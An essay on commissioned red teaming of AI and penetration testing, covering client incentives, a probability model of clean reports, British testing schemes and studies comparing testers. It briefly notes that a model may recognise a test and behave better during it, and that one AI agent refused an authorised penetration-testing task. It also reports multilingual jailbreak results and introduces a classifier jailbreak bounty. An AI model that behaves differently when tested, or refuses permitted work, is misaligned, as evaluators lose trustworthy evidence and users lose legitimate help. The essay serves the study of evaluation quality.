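# Commercial third-party red teaming of AI: incentives and the quality of its evidence

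## How commissioned red teaming works and what a clean report can show

Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find out how it fails. The name comes from military war games in which American "blue teams" played against enemy "red teams". The term spread to computer security and from there to the AI industry, according to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Companies that build AI models red-team their own products and also pay outside firms to do it. The company that pays usually decides what the firm may test, for how long, and how much of the result anyone else can read.

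The best-established commercial form of red teaming is the penetration test, an authorised simulated attack on a computer system that ends in a report of the weaknesses found. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, from the American standards agency NIST, divides the work into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. During discovery, the testers map the machines and services on a network and compare them with databases of known vulnerabilities. During the attack, they try to exploit what they have found, often combining several small weaknesses to get further than any one would allow. A successful exploit confirms that the vulnerability is real. Security professionals tend to reserve the term "red teaming" for broader exercises that also test an organisation's defenders; the American control text in ATO Pathways' *CA 8.2* includes attacks by email, by telephone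 and in person.

Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the British communications regulator, describes four steps in red teaming an AI model: set up a team and its objectives, write attack prompts and enter them, analyse which ones drew harmful output, then act on the findings and possibly publish them. A benchmark puts the same prompts to every model, but red teamers change theirs as they go, which makes red teaming flexible and its results hard to compare.

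A language model accepts any text, so nobody can list all its inputs the way a network engineer lists addresses. Its outputs can also vary for the same prompt. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reports that Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts for the model card of Claude 2, an early model, and that in one of the four flagged cases the attack worked on only about half of the responses. A tester who had tried that prompt once might have missed the problem.

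AI red teamers also have no agreed list of flaws like the US National Vulnerability Database, where penetration testers can look up known weaknesses. Participants in CSET's December 2024 workshop could not point to settled best practices for AI red teaming, and what counts as "breaking" a model remained an open question. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) had already called the practice unstructured, with undefined scope and no common protocol for reporting. Testers aim to cover a model's whole "harm surface", a phrase from *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), but its full extent is unknown, so nobody can say what fraction of it a given test covered.

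### One contract from start to finish

In a commissioned test, a client orders a test of its own system and usually pays for it. The tester is the outside person or firm that does the work. Others, such as customers, regulators or the public, rely on the result without having taken part in the test. In everyday usage the tester is a "third party", but *FLARE-AI* (2026) classes contracted evaluation as second-party and reserves "third-party" for evaluators who are independent of the company.

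The British government's CHECK scheme, which approves penetration-testing firms for work on public bodies and critical infrastructure, sets out the usual steps in writing. The National Cyber Security Centre's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) requires testers to have professional titles and security clearance. The centre samples the firms' work during the year, but the client picks the firm.

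The two sides then agree on the scope, which sets out the system the testers will attack, the methods they may use, the threats they will imitate and the number of days a thorough job needs. A client may put a component off limits, perhaps because a crash there would be dangerous. The tester must then assess it some other way, for example by checking its version and patch numbers against known weaknesses. Some clients ask for a test that the firm knows will not help them understand their weaknesses. The firm has to explain this and propose an alternative. If the client insists, the firm must record its advice and the client's decision in the report.

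Access comes next. It covers the models, data, records and staff that the tester is allowed to use. A penetration tester needs network diagrams, security procedures and working test accounts. An AI tester's access can range from the public product to model internals, training records and staff interviews. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments of leading AI companies rely on public information and public products.

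During the test, the firm stays in contact with the client. NIST notes that an organisation's policies may rule out particular tools or restrict the attack to certain hours. The testers then write up each weakness with a severity rating and a proposed remedy. NCSC requires CHECK firms to explain any reduction in a severity rating, list what was out of scope and state any other client restriction that affected the work. Readers depend on these disclosures more than on almost anything else in the report.

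The client can comment on a draft of the report. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, and they also want the conclusions protected from undue influence. Both are needed because testers do misread systems, and a client who is allowed to dispute the facts may also try to change the tone.

Ordinary security testing and AI testing differ most in how reports are published. A penetration-test report goes to the client, which may show it to customers and auditors. Under CHECK, firms must also send the NCSC their reports on systems classified below SECRET, whether or not the client wants this. NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024) says that some customers are uncomfortable with this requirement and promises not to "name and shame" them. AI developers work under no comparable scheme. Brundage and colleagues report that developers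 grant non-public access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and that they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Such a contract may include a redaction right, which lets the client have material cut from a report before it appears.

### The incentives of client and tester

A testing firm depends on repeat business, and the client decides whether to hire it again. Being invited back can matter to AI testers even when they are paid little, because otherwise they lose access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues describe an implicit pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that might put that access at risk.

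Price competition also encourages less thorough testing. Buyers who cannot tell a good test from a mediocre one can still compare quotes, and the simplest way for a tester to quote less is to spend fewer days. *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023), an interview study of people who attack systems for a living, tentatively links tight time budgets and limited access to test systems with poor coverage. Even an honest tester with one week for a large application will miss things, and everyone involved may know it.

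Some buyers want a clean report, meaning one that lists no serious finding. Include Security's *Misinterpreted*, a testing firm's account of its own trade, opens with a client protesting that it cannot show the report to its customers: "I need a clean report!" This client wants a sales document, so a serious finding lowers the report's value. Brundage and colleagues warn of the "rubber stamping" that they say occurred in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis, when auditors competed for contracts from the companies they examined. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) draws a parallel with credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the issuers of the securities they rated. The paper's simulations of evaluator capture add little support, because runs with simple programmed agents pointed towards a more concentrated market and two runs with language models as agents pointed the other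 way.

Other incentives favour candour. Attackers are not bound by the agreed scope of a test, and a company that stores its customers' money has a strong reason to learn of a flaw before a thief does. A tester's reputation also depends on readers believing its reports, so a firm known for missing obvious flaws will lose the clients who care. Outside tests do lead to fixes. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release testing by the British and American government AI institutes, which identified safety problems that the developers then addressed before release. Those testers were public bodies that did not depend on fees from the developers, so the example is better evidence for outside testing in general than for paid testing.

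A client's interest in finding a flaw depends largely on who would be harmed by it. If the flaw would hurt the client, the client has good reason to commission a test and learn about it early. If it would mostly hurt strangers, as when a model gives dangerous help to a criminal, the client gains less from the finding and may lose more if it is published. Commercial AI safety testing covers both kinds of flaw, often under one contract.

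### How far a clean report should move belief

A simple model helps trace the effect of these incentives. If a system has a serious flaw, a reader of the report will learn of it only if the flaw is in scope (probability s), the tester detects it given that it is in scope (probability d), and the report discloses it given that the tester detected it (probability r). The chance that the reader learns of the flaw is therefore s × d × r.

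Part of this comes from accounting. *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, quotes DeAngelo's 1981 definition of audit quality as the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it, or d × r. Commissioned red teaming needs the extra factor s because the client has so much say over where the tester looks.

Let p be the probability, before the test, that a serious flaw exists, and assume for now that testers raise no false alarms. A flawed system then produces a clean report with probability 1 − sdr, and a sound system always produces one. By Bayes' rule,

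P(flaw | clean report) = p(1 − sdr) / [p(1 − sdr) + (1 − p)].

A clean report multiplies the odds of a flaw by 1 − sdr. The table starts from even odds (p = 0.5), and its inputs are illustrative, not estimates for any real firm.

| Test | s | d | r | s × d × r | Probability of a flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak test | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Strong test | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.855 | 0.13 |
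| Strong test, but half of all findings withheld | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Perfect tester, narrow scope | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.41 |

A clean report from the weak test lowers the reader's probability of a flaw only from 0.5 to 0.42, even though none of the test's inputs looks especially bad. A clean report from a perfect tester with a narrow scope lowers it only slightly more. Because the factors multiply, their product can't exceed the smallest one. If the client suppresses half of what the tester finds, the probability can't fall below one in three, however skilled the tester is.

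Repeating the weak test with the same scope helps only to a limited extent. If each run has a fresh chance to detect and report a flaw, two clean reports lower the probability of a flaw to about 0.37. Further clean reports can't lower it below about 0.29, because the test can't find flaws outside its scope however many times it is run.

Unlike a clean report, one serious finding takes the probability of a flaw to 1 whether the test was weak or strong, provided there are no false alarms. If a sound system instead yields a false finding one time in a hundred, a finding from the weak test still raises the probability from 0.5 to about 0.96. CSET notes that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. Assuming no false alarms is reasonable for penetration tests, where the tester can break in and show the result, but less so for AI models. Ofcom warns that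 human reviewers and automated classifiers both misjudge outputs, so a finding is stronger evidence when someone else can reproduce it.

Kaur, who works at a security company's research laboratory, points out that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a failure when harmful outputs are common. Her example compares two models, one that misbehaves on 1 per cent of prompts and one that does so on 0.5 per cent. After 520 prompts, a clean result carries about 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. Both results favour the better model, because the worse one should have failed about five times and the better one two or three. This applies to questions about how often a model misbehaves. When the question is whether a model can produce some catastrophic output at all, Kaur agrees that a reproduced failure is strong evidence and a clean result is close to none.

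Her figures also show that d depends heavily on how often the flaw appears. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in a hundred, a run of 520 independent prompts will catch it with probability 0.995. At one in a thousand the probability drops to about 0.41, and at one in ten thousand to about 0.05. Skilled testers who adapt their attacks can do far better than a fixed list of prompts, but a reader needs to know how much better. Kaur recommends measuring this with a positive control, which means running the same procedure on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability and counting how often the procedure finds it. She writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost none publish the resulting rate. Even a published rate would be too high if the model under test recognises the test and behaves better during it.

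A clean report can also miss flaws because the scope of testing was too narrow. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, put 75 harmful requests to a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and got no unsafe answers in English. The same requests in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog drew 35 unsafe answers out of 375. Software translated the requests and graded the answers, and no native speaker checked the labels, so the exact rate is not very reliable. Still, honest and competent testers contracted to cover only English would have given this model a clean report, with no chance of finding the flaws in the other five languages.

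The reader of a clean report rarely learns any of the three numbers. Include Security lists uncomfortable reasons why a report may contain few findings: a narrow scope, too little time, a faulty test environment, no source code and unskilled testers. The narrow scope lowers s and the rest lower d. Nothing on the list concerns r, although the client's plea for a clean report is a request to lower r. The firm prefers a thorough test that finds real vulnerabilities, followed by confirmation that the client fixed them, to an empty report from a short and constrained test. This preference fits the model, because findings are evidence that the tester could detect flaws and was free to disclose them.

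Participants in a Danish study of small software firms, *No Silver Bullet* (2025), likewise held that whoever receives a penetration-test report must understand what the testers were trying to do and how. An expert can make a rough guess at s and d from a scope statement and a description of the method. The report is almost no help in estimating r, because a report from which the client removed the only serious finding can look exactly like a report on a system that never had one. An outsider can estimate r only from other evidence: the contract, a copy of the report filed with a regulator, or a second test of the same system by someone the client did not choose.

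## Penetration testing in Britain: how buyers shape the scope and the report

*Analysis and recommendations for standardization in penetration testing and vulnerability assessment* (Knowles, Baron and McGarr, 2015) describes in detail how clients in Britain use their control over a penetration test. It draws on interviews with 54 people: 32 from testing firms, 15 from clients and 7 from industry bodies and government. The clients ranged from businesses with fewer than ten employees to organisations with more than a thousand, and five of the 15 client interviewees worked in local government.

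Knowles and Baron were researchers at Lancaster University. McGarr's job at the British Standards Institution (BSI) was to develop new areas of standards. BSI published the study, which Lancaster's catalogue lists as a commissioned report. All three of the study's recommendations call for new standards or guidelines, and according to Lancaster University, BSI planned to use the findings to gauge demand for such standards. The recommendations therefore deserve more caution than the interviews, in which many testers were openly hostile to standards for their work.

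Knowles, Baron and McGarr published a peer-reviewed version a year later, *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem* (2016). It draws on the same interviews, so it adds detail but does not independently confirm the results.

### What CHECK and CREST verify

The NCSC runs CHECK now, but in 2015 the scheme belonged to CESG, the information-security arm of the intelligence agency GCHQ. To join, a firm had to submit its testing method and examples of past reports, and have at least one approved team leader and one approved team member. Public bodies, including local councils, had to undergo a CHECK test to use the Public Services Network, which connected them to one another.

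CREST, a not-for-profit industry body, does a similar job for the private market. It assesses how a member firm protects client information, runs its operations, carries out tests and trains its staff. Members must also have a complaints procedure that lets clients take disputes to CREST. CREST sets exams for individual testers at several levels. It estimated that a candidate needed about 2,500 hours of experience for the lowest level and 10,000 for the "certified" level. A further qualification covers long simulated attacks on critical infrastructure, mainly for the CBEST programme in banking. Some CREST exams also count towards CHECK status, but CREST says that a pass shows only technical competence and that the NCSC decides whether to grant the status.

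The people Knowles and colleagues interviewed thought well of these qualifications, and most believed that Britain was ahead of other countries in assessing testers. They complained about problems before testing began and after it ended, which Knowles and colleagues describe in their journal article as market failures. CHECK and CREST could establish that a tester was competent, but a competent tester still had to work within the scope the client had signed.

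### How penalties shrink the scope

A testing firm usually sent the client a questionnaire, drew up a proposal and negotiated it, sometimes over several rounds, until the client signed. Several clients who needed CHECK tests told Knowles and colleagues that their peers deliberately kept the scope narrow during these negotiations. They said the scheme was punitive and a smaller test was less likely to find a problem. Two CHECK firms had heard of the same practice.

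One client wanted a wide scope because a single broad test would cost less than a compulsory test of the systems connected to the network and a separate, voluntary test of everything else. But any additional weakness that the broad test found would count against the client under the scheme and make the client look less secure than peers who had tested less.

Knowles and colleagues do not describe the penalty, but it presumably threatened a council's connection to the network, since the council needed the test to use it. The evidence that clients narrowed the scope is also indirect. No client is recorded as admitting it, and Knowles and colleagues do not report how many people accused their peers. Ten of the interviewed testers worked for CHECK firms and should have been well placed to see clients cut the scope, yet the two firms that mentioned it had only heard about it. However, clients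 have little reason to confess to a researcher, and firms have little reason to accuse their customers. Comparing the scopes that clients chose before and after a change in the penalty would provide much better evidence.

The motive is easy to work out even if its effect in Britain is uncertain. Suppose a client can include a component in the test at cost c. The component has a serious flaw with probability p, and the tester will detect it with probability d. Learning of the flaw early is worth V to the client, because the client can repair it before an attacker arrives. A reported finding also costs the client F in penalties, lost sales or embarrassment. The client's expected gain from including the component is

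p × d × (V − F) − c.

As F rises, this gain falls. Once F exceeds V, the client would rather not have the finding, and the components most likely to contain flaws become the least attractive to test. The table shows this for two servers, using invented values of 100 for V, 5 for c and 0.5 for d.

| Penalty for a finding (F) | Gain from testing an old server (p = 0.6) | Gain from testing a new server (p = 0.1) | Client's choice if it must test at least one |
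|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | −1 | Old server |
| 150 | −20 | −7.5 | New server |

The client tests the server it is worried about when the penalty is low, and the one it expects to pass when the penalty is high. A reader who knew these probabilities and treated the two servers as independent would start with a 64 per cent probability that at least one had a serious flaw. A clean report on the old server would lower that to 49 per cent, but an equally honest report from the same tester on the new server would lower it only to 62 per cent.

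This model assumes that the client knows roughly where its weak points are and that nobody else controls the scope. Under this model, a regulator could lower F for any client willing to do the repairs by penalising it for leaving a flaw unrepaired but not for finding one. A heavy penalty for an actual breach would raise V. The clients in the British study asked mainly for better guidance on scoping, because the Cabinet Office's document had only two pages of content. Better guidance would help a council that did not know where to draw the boundary, but it would do little about one that had drawn it to avoid findings.

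### Tests bought for a certificate

A finding can lead to lost sales as well as a fine. Michel (2017), in *The Validity of Penetration Tests*, argues that compliance rules distort test results because a certificate gives a company access to customers it could not otherwise reach. Michel was a penetration tester at the American firm Coalfire, writing for ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure information systems. His main example is FedRAMP, the scheme that clears cloud services for use by the US government. He values the market it opened at 80 billion dollars, but that was the entire federal IT budget, and cloud services could only have been part of it. A company that wants those sales but has little interest in security can choose and pay its own assessor, then help decide what the testers attack.

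In the most extreme case Michel mentions, a client offered two internet addresses as an indication of the security of an entire cloud infrastructure. He also describes clients who could not understand how testers had broken into an already accredited system during a second test with a wider scope. He draws on professional experience and gives no counts or client names. He allows for innocent explanations, since the client or its assessor can be unaware of what is on the network, or can discover only after the test that the scope was wrong.

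The payment-card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, required companies to have a penetration test at least once a year and after any significant change to their systems. Companies that failed to comply could face fines. The standard required approved vendors for the simpler quarterly scans, but for penetration tests it recommended some qualifications and required none. The company's assessor had to judge whether the test was good enough.

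Clients can also limit a test after agreeing on which systems it covers. Several firms told Knowles and colleagues that they did not exploit vulnerabilities by default, and one said most of its clients disliked exploitation. Another firm estimated "on the balance of probability" whether an attack would have worked. Some clients refused to let testers exploit a flaw but gave them a login so that they could continue as if they had. This is a sensible way to protect a live service, and it still shows what an intruder could do next, but it does not prove that the flaw can be exploited.

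In tests that involved deceiving staff, testers proposed targets and the client approved them. Several firms said that clients sent back a different list. For example, testers might have identified a senior executive from public sources, but the client wanted them to try more junior staff. The client's reasons could be legal, personal or strategic. In any of these cases, the client learned little from the test about the executive an attacker might have chosen.

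The time a client buys also limits a test. Rapid7's *Under the Hoodie 2019* (2019) covers 180 tests that the American security company carried out between September 2018 and May 2019. Clients bought about 80 hours on average, roughly two weeks of one person's time, although a few tests ran to several hundred hours. The next edition, which covers 206 tests up to June 2020, gives a range of about 35 to 150 hours, depending on the size and complexity of the network and how deeply the client wanted it tested. Planning and reconnaissance took about a tenth of the time in ordinary network tests and up to a quarter in red-team exercises.

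In the later set of the same data, 52 per cent of the tests clients commissioned examined a network from the outside and 27 per cent started from inside it. Red-team exercises and source code reviews each made up less than 3 per cent. Tests normally excluded attacks meant to knock a service offline, since few clients want an outage and such attacks could also disrupt other networks. Leaving something out of scope can therefore be reasonable, provided nobody later treats the report as covering it.

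In Rapid7's 2019 data, testers found at least one vulnerability in 96 per cent of network and application tests. Many were fairly minor, such as outdated encryption, and only about a fifth of the external tests led to access to the internal network. A report with no serious findings is therefore plausible, but one with no findings is unusual enough that a reader should first check the scope and the hours spent testing. Rapid7 sells penetration tests and surveyed its own testers, so its figures may not apply to cheaper firms. The figures also do not separate clients who needed a certificate from those who wanted to improve their security, a comparison needed to test Michel's argument.

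### Buyers who could not tell good tests from bad

A vulnerability scan relies mostly on software to find and list known weaknesses. In a penetration test, a skilled person should investigate the results and try to get further into the system. In Britain, firms sold both under the same name, and testers complained to Knowles and colleagues about rivals who did this. One client said the reports it received were "often basically a Nessus output in PDF format". Nessus is a popular scanning program.

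Clients often could not tell firms apart, even when the firms had CHECK or CREST approval. One client said "it almost feels like you need to be an expert yourself" to hire an expert. Testers blamed the clients, who they said did not understand what they needed, gave firms little chance to discuss it during competitive tenders and then decided mainly on price. Some testers thought clients did not care about quality, wanted "a tick in the box", as one put it, and resented any problems the test found.

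The testers had an interest in saying this, since a firm that loses a contract on price would prefer to think the buyer chose badly. But the clients' own confusion makes the complaint believable, because a buyer who cannot tell a ten-day test from a two-day one has little reason to pay for the longer one.

Knowles and colleagues suggest that the complaints on both sides are arguably a problem of terminology. They recommend standard names for different levels of testing, so that buyers can compare equivalent tests. Eighteen testers and five clients supported consistent terms, although the interviewers did not have time to ask everyone. Standard names would help buyers who want a thorough test but can't identify one. They would help much less when a buyer only wants to satisfy a rule, because that buyer could use the clearer labels to find the cheapest test that does so.

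The testers' experience with a public standard suggests that demand from buyers matters more than labels. OWASP, a community project on software security, had published a standard for verifying the security of web applications. Many of the testers that Knowles and colleagues interviewed did not know of it. Two had used it, but only because a client asked. Another thought that even experienced staff could not meet its requirements in the time clients were willing to pay for. One firm did not use the standard but found it "good as a sales tool". Another tester said the industry would adopt it quickly if buyers wanted it.

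### What clients received, and who checked it

Eight clients, each from a different organisation, told Knowles and colleagues what they thought of report quality, and their opinions ranged from "very impressed" to "atrocious". Testers were generally happy with their own reports and scathing about everyone else's. The smallest clients were the most satisfied, while larger ones saw more variation. Larger organisations usually have more technical staff, so the small clients may have been satisfied partly because they could not recognise a poor report.

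Firms also scored the severity of vulnerabilities in different ways. Many used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a public method for giving each flaw a number, but criticised it for ignoring how several medium flaws can combine into a serious one. Some modified the scores and others used their own systems. Clients found it hard to compare one firm's results with another's or to tell whether their security had improved. The testers strongly opposed a compulsory scoring system because they saw their judgement as part of what they sold.

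Reports also often omitted a proof of concept, a command or short script that demonstrates the flaw, which made findings hard to verify. Only nine testers, from seven firms, said their reports included one. Most clients wanted one so that they could check for themselves whether a repair had worked. Most firms instead offered a retest, usually at extra cost. One tester called the omission a "business decision", and another said firms typically produced this material anyway to do the retest. Here the testing firm gained by withholding information from the client, which is a separate problem from clients withholding it from everyone else.

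Neither publication describes a client who had a finding removed or softened. The study was mainly about standards, so the lack of an example is weak evidence that this never happened. Many clients said the summaries for managers were too technical and often needed rewriting for internal use. Such rewriting is not improper, but it means senior managers may have read the client's version of the result instead of the tester's.

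The closest thing to pressure on a report's contents was over whether to name employees who had fallen for a deception. Seven testers from six firms said they left the names out, and five from two firms said they included them. Two testers had felt pressure from clients to disclose names. One tester who opposed anonymity argued that the client owned the results because it had commissioned the test. The dispute was about protecting staff, but the same reasoning would give a client control over any other finding.

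CESG reviewed CHECK reports for quality and raised any problems with the firm or the client, whereas CREST did not audit its members' reports. Two testers thought CREST should audit them, but Knowles and colleagues expected resistance, partly because private clients want their reports kept confidential. CESG also audited CHECK firms annually, but each firm submitted two examples of its best technical work, so the audit could not show how good its ordinary work was.

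The current rules are better in this respect, because the NCSC picks its own samples from the reports that firms must send it. Cradduck (2025), in *What testers need to know about the changes to the CHECK scheme*, a blog post from a testing firm, tells testers to expect frequent and detailed reviews. But the NCSC shares the results only with the firm, so a buyer learns that the firm is still in the scheme but not whether its reports are among the best or only just acceptable.

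A review of reports also can't show what the testers missed. Michel contrasts penetration testing with the US Air Force's system for calibrating measuring equipment, in which quality assessors independently verify 5 per cent of a technician's output. These back-checks show whether the original measurements were accurate. If the results disagree, the technician has to repeat the work and the assessors look for the cause. A laboratory that falls short loses its certification and has its past work re-audited. Michel knew of no compliance scheme in information security with an equivalent standard.

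### How much still applies

The British interviews are more than a decade old, and CHECK has changed since. Under the NCSC standard of November 2024, the client's risk owners and technical staff must attend the scoping meeting. The test leader must identify the testing needed for a full picture of the system's weaknesses, including in the components the client trusts least. If the final scope is smaller than this ideal, the report must explain how the parties reduced it. The standard also rejects heavy reliance on automated scanners without enough interpretation, which addresses the old complaint about scans sold as tests. These rules make a narrow scope easier to notice, but a wider one still requires the client's agreement.

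The NCSC also urges clients to treat a CHECK test as a way to improve security and not as a "tick-box exercise", which suggests that some still treat it as one. Its promise not to name and shame organisations removes one way a finding could harm a client, but it does not cover what the client's customers, managers or other regulators might do with the report.

Other recent evidence is consistent with parts of the British study but doesn't test its central claim. *Understanding Hackers' Work*, the 2023 interview study, linked short time budgets to poor coverage but didn't examine whether penalties made clients buy less. The consultants behind the Penetration Testing Execution Standard, some of them from outside Britain, say that businesses get low-quality work because the trade lacks a common standard. In IT Security Guru's *Pentesting is dead. Long live pentesting* (2026), Martin Saunders,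 the chief technology officer of a security firm, was still asking what a penetration test means.

The proposed national standard ran into difficulty almost immediately. Participants at a BSI workshop in July 2015 said it could not go ahead unless both CESG and CREST explicitly supported it.

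## Same target, different testers: how much skill and access change the result

A client who commissions one penetration test can't know which flaws another firm would have listed. A few research teams have studied this by giving several testers the same target.

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, recruited ten security professionals to attack a large research university's live computer science networks, which contained about 8,000 machines. Every participant received the same scope, the same kind of virtual machine, an account with student permissions and a flat fee of $2,000 for at least ten hours of work.

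The two weakest participants each reported three valid flaws, and the two most productive each reported 13. Together the ten participants found 49 different flaws. Most of them found the same two, but most of the other flaws were each found by only one or two people. If the university had hired only one of the most productive testers and repaired every flaw that tester reported, 36 of the 49 would have remained. With one of the weakest, 46 would have remained. Scope and disclosure were the same for everyone, so these differences come from the probability of detection. Individual participants found between 6 and 27 per cent of the known flaws. Their true detection rates must be lower, because the network also had flaws that none of the ten found.

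Every participant found at least one critical flaw that gave system or administrator access. A client who only wanted to know whether an intruder could get in would have got the same answer from any of them. The choice of tester mattered far more for a client who planned to fix the listed flaws and then treat the network as secure.

The set-up may explain part of the spread. Most penetration tests last one to two weeks, and the slower participants might have caught up with more time, although time spent actively typing did not predict success. The top scorer had done a lot of reconnaissance before receiving a virtual machine. The IT staff also knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked. But the recordings suggest a difference in skill. Everyone began with automated scans. The best participants then checked the results thoroughly by hand, while the weaker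 ones trusted the tools too much and missed openings.

Reviewers who read source code differ just as much. *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection of Software Vulnerabilities*, a doctoral dissertation at Berkeley, describes a study in which researchers hired 30 developers to review one small web application by hand. The application had seven known vulnerabilities, so the researchers could check each review against a list of right answers, which a client never has. None of the developers found all seven, and overall effectiveness was low and varied widely. Reviewers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so a long list of findings did not by itself indicate a careful reviewer.

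*Vulnerability Detection is Just the Beginning* (2021) describes a preliminary study in which students used five techniques to look for flaws in a medical records system. They found the most vulnerabilities per hour with exploratory manual penetration testing, where the tester decides what to try next, but their performance also varied most with this technique. They did this exercise at the end of their course, when they knew the system and the subject better, which may explain some of the high yield. The wide variation would still make sense, since this technique depends most on the tester's judgement.

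### Experience and certificates as signals of skill

A client who can't judge a tester's work directly has to rely on signals such as experience and qualifications. In the Berkeley study, neither experience nor education correlated with how well a reviewer did. With only 30 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a modest benefit but probably would have detected a large one.

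In the university network test, certificates did not clearly predict how many flaws a tester found. Four of the ten professionals listed the OSCP, a widely held qualification for penetration testers. Two of them found seven valid flaws each, and the other two found three each. The top scorer listed several other certificates from the same family, but a participant who runs a penetration-testing firm and also listed a certificate found only five flaws. Self-ratings were not a clear guide either. The three highest scorers all rated their hacking skill at 8 out of 10, but so did someone who came seventh. Ten people are too few to settle the matter, and Lin and colleagues did not set out to compare certified testers with uncertified ones.

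Lin and colleagues call certificates reliable indicators of competence, based on surveys of salaries and employers' preferences. These surveys show that employers will pay for certificates, but not that certificate holders find more flaws. Employers who can't tell good testers from bad ones might pay for certificates anyway.

A certification exam is also weaker evidence of a tester's skill if its contents leak. In August 2020, files about two of CREST's higher-level exams appeared on GitHub and Dropbox. CREST suspended both exams for up to a month, according to Vumetric's *CREST cancels two UK infosec accreditation exams* (2020). Some of the material came from NCC Group, a large testing firm and CREST member. One file offered a "clone of the app exam so u can pass 1st time", according to Computing's *NCC Group's internal training data*. Hundreds of files leaked, some of them duplicates, and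 PortSwigger's *Security consulting firm insists no student gained an unfair advantage* reports that 25 were considered problematic.

The investigation took a year. Muncaster reports in *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal* that the National Cyber Security Centre also made its own inquiry. CREST held NCC Group "vicariously responsible" for the employees involved. NCC Group (2021) replied that the conduct dated from about 2012 to 2014. It said that the investigation had found no evidence that the company knew of or condoned the conduct, and that there was no evidence that any of its candidates had gained an unfair advantage.

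Outsiders can't check this, because CREST kept the investigator's full report confidential. Vumetric's *We'd love to report on the outcome of the CREST exam cheatsheet probe* (2021) gives CREST's explanation that the report contained information obtained in confidence. The affair makes a pass weaker evidence of skill, because a client reading a certificate from those years can't tell whether the holder had seen the leaked notes. It does not show that certified testers were incompetent, since a candidate who had the notes may have been able to pass without them.

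### What access adds

Skill and access are hard to separate, because a tester who can read the source code looks for different things from one who can only use the finished product. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security*, Finifter and Wagner compared the two approaches on nine versions of the same web application, each built by a different professional team in 30 hours for a programming contest. Finifter spent between 99 and 256 minutes reading the source code of each version. The researchers then ran an automated penetration-testing tool against the working applications from the outside.

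Finifter found 71 vulnerabilities and the tool found 39, but only 19 were on both lists. The manual review found all 16 weaknesses that affected a whole application, such as insecure password storage. An outside tester can't directly see how an application stores passwords, so better access probably explains part of this result. The comparison doesn't show how much, because one tester was a person and the other a program.

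Of the 20 vulnerabilities that only the tool found, eight were in code from outside frameworks, which the manual review did not cover. For another eight, Finifter had found a similar flaw elsewhere in the same application, so he knew what to look for but overlooked these. He may have lacked the knowledge to find the remaining four. Narrow scope and human inconsistency therefore accounted for more of the misses than lack of knowledge did.

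Information about where to look helps too. Lin and colleagues took four flaws that human participants had found and ARTEMIS, their AI testing system, had missed. They gave ARTEMIS hints of varying strength and up to two hours for each attempt, and it found each flaw at least once. One was a badly configured mail server, which it identified with any of the three stronger hints but missed with the two weakest. ARTEMIS could carry out the attacks, so its main difficulty was noticing the weaknesses. A client gives testers the same kind of hints when it provides documents and access to its engineers.

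### AI-run testing and the gap between testers

If every firm used the same software, the choice of firm might matter less. Lin and colleagues tested this idea indirectly by running several AI systems on the university network under the same conditions as the ten professionals. They scored each valid finding for technical difficulty and severity, with extra credit for exploiting the flaw. A version of ARTEMIS that combined several companies' models made nine valid findings and came second overall, behind one of the professionals.

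The other AI systems did much worse, and their results varied as much as the people's did. Five of the systems used the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5, with different software to plan the work and run the tools.

| Software running GPT-5 | Valid findings | Total submitted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | 6 | 11 | 53.2 |
| Codex | 4 | 7 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent | 4 | 5 | 19.4 |
| MAPTA | 0 (refused the task) | 0 | 0 |
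| Incalmo | 0 (stalled early on) | 0 | 0 |

The ten professionals scored between 25.4 and 111.4. Automation had not removed the variation between testers, but much of it now came from the choice and set-up of the software, which a client may find even harder to judge than a person's record. The AI systems also raised more false alarms. Five of the 11 submissions from ARTEMIS with GPT-5 were duplicates or wrong, while nearly all the human submissions were valid.

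Newer models have overtaken every model in this test, so its ranking of people and machines is out of date. Cost may already have changed the market more than skill has. ARTEMIS with GPT-5 cost about $18 an hour to run, and a client who can afford several separate tests depends less on any one tester.

People and software also missed different flaws. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw in a remote-control device, but ARTEMIS missed it because it had trouble with graphical interfaces. Both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that no human participant could break into, because the participants' browsers refused to load its login page. A mixed team would have found both flaws, while two firms running the same AI system could easily miss the same one.

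### An invited bounty and a public challenge

The largest comparisons in AI safety testing come from contests. Anthropic ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for each flaw they report, on its Constitutional Classifiers, and then ran a challenge open to anyone. The classifiers are separate models that screen users' messages and the chatbot's answers, and block dangerous content about weapons. A jailbreak is a way around such safeguards, and it counts as universal if it works on nearly all the forbidden questions in a subject.

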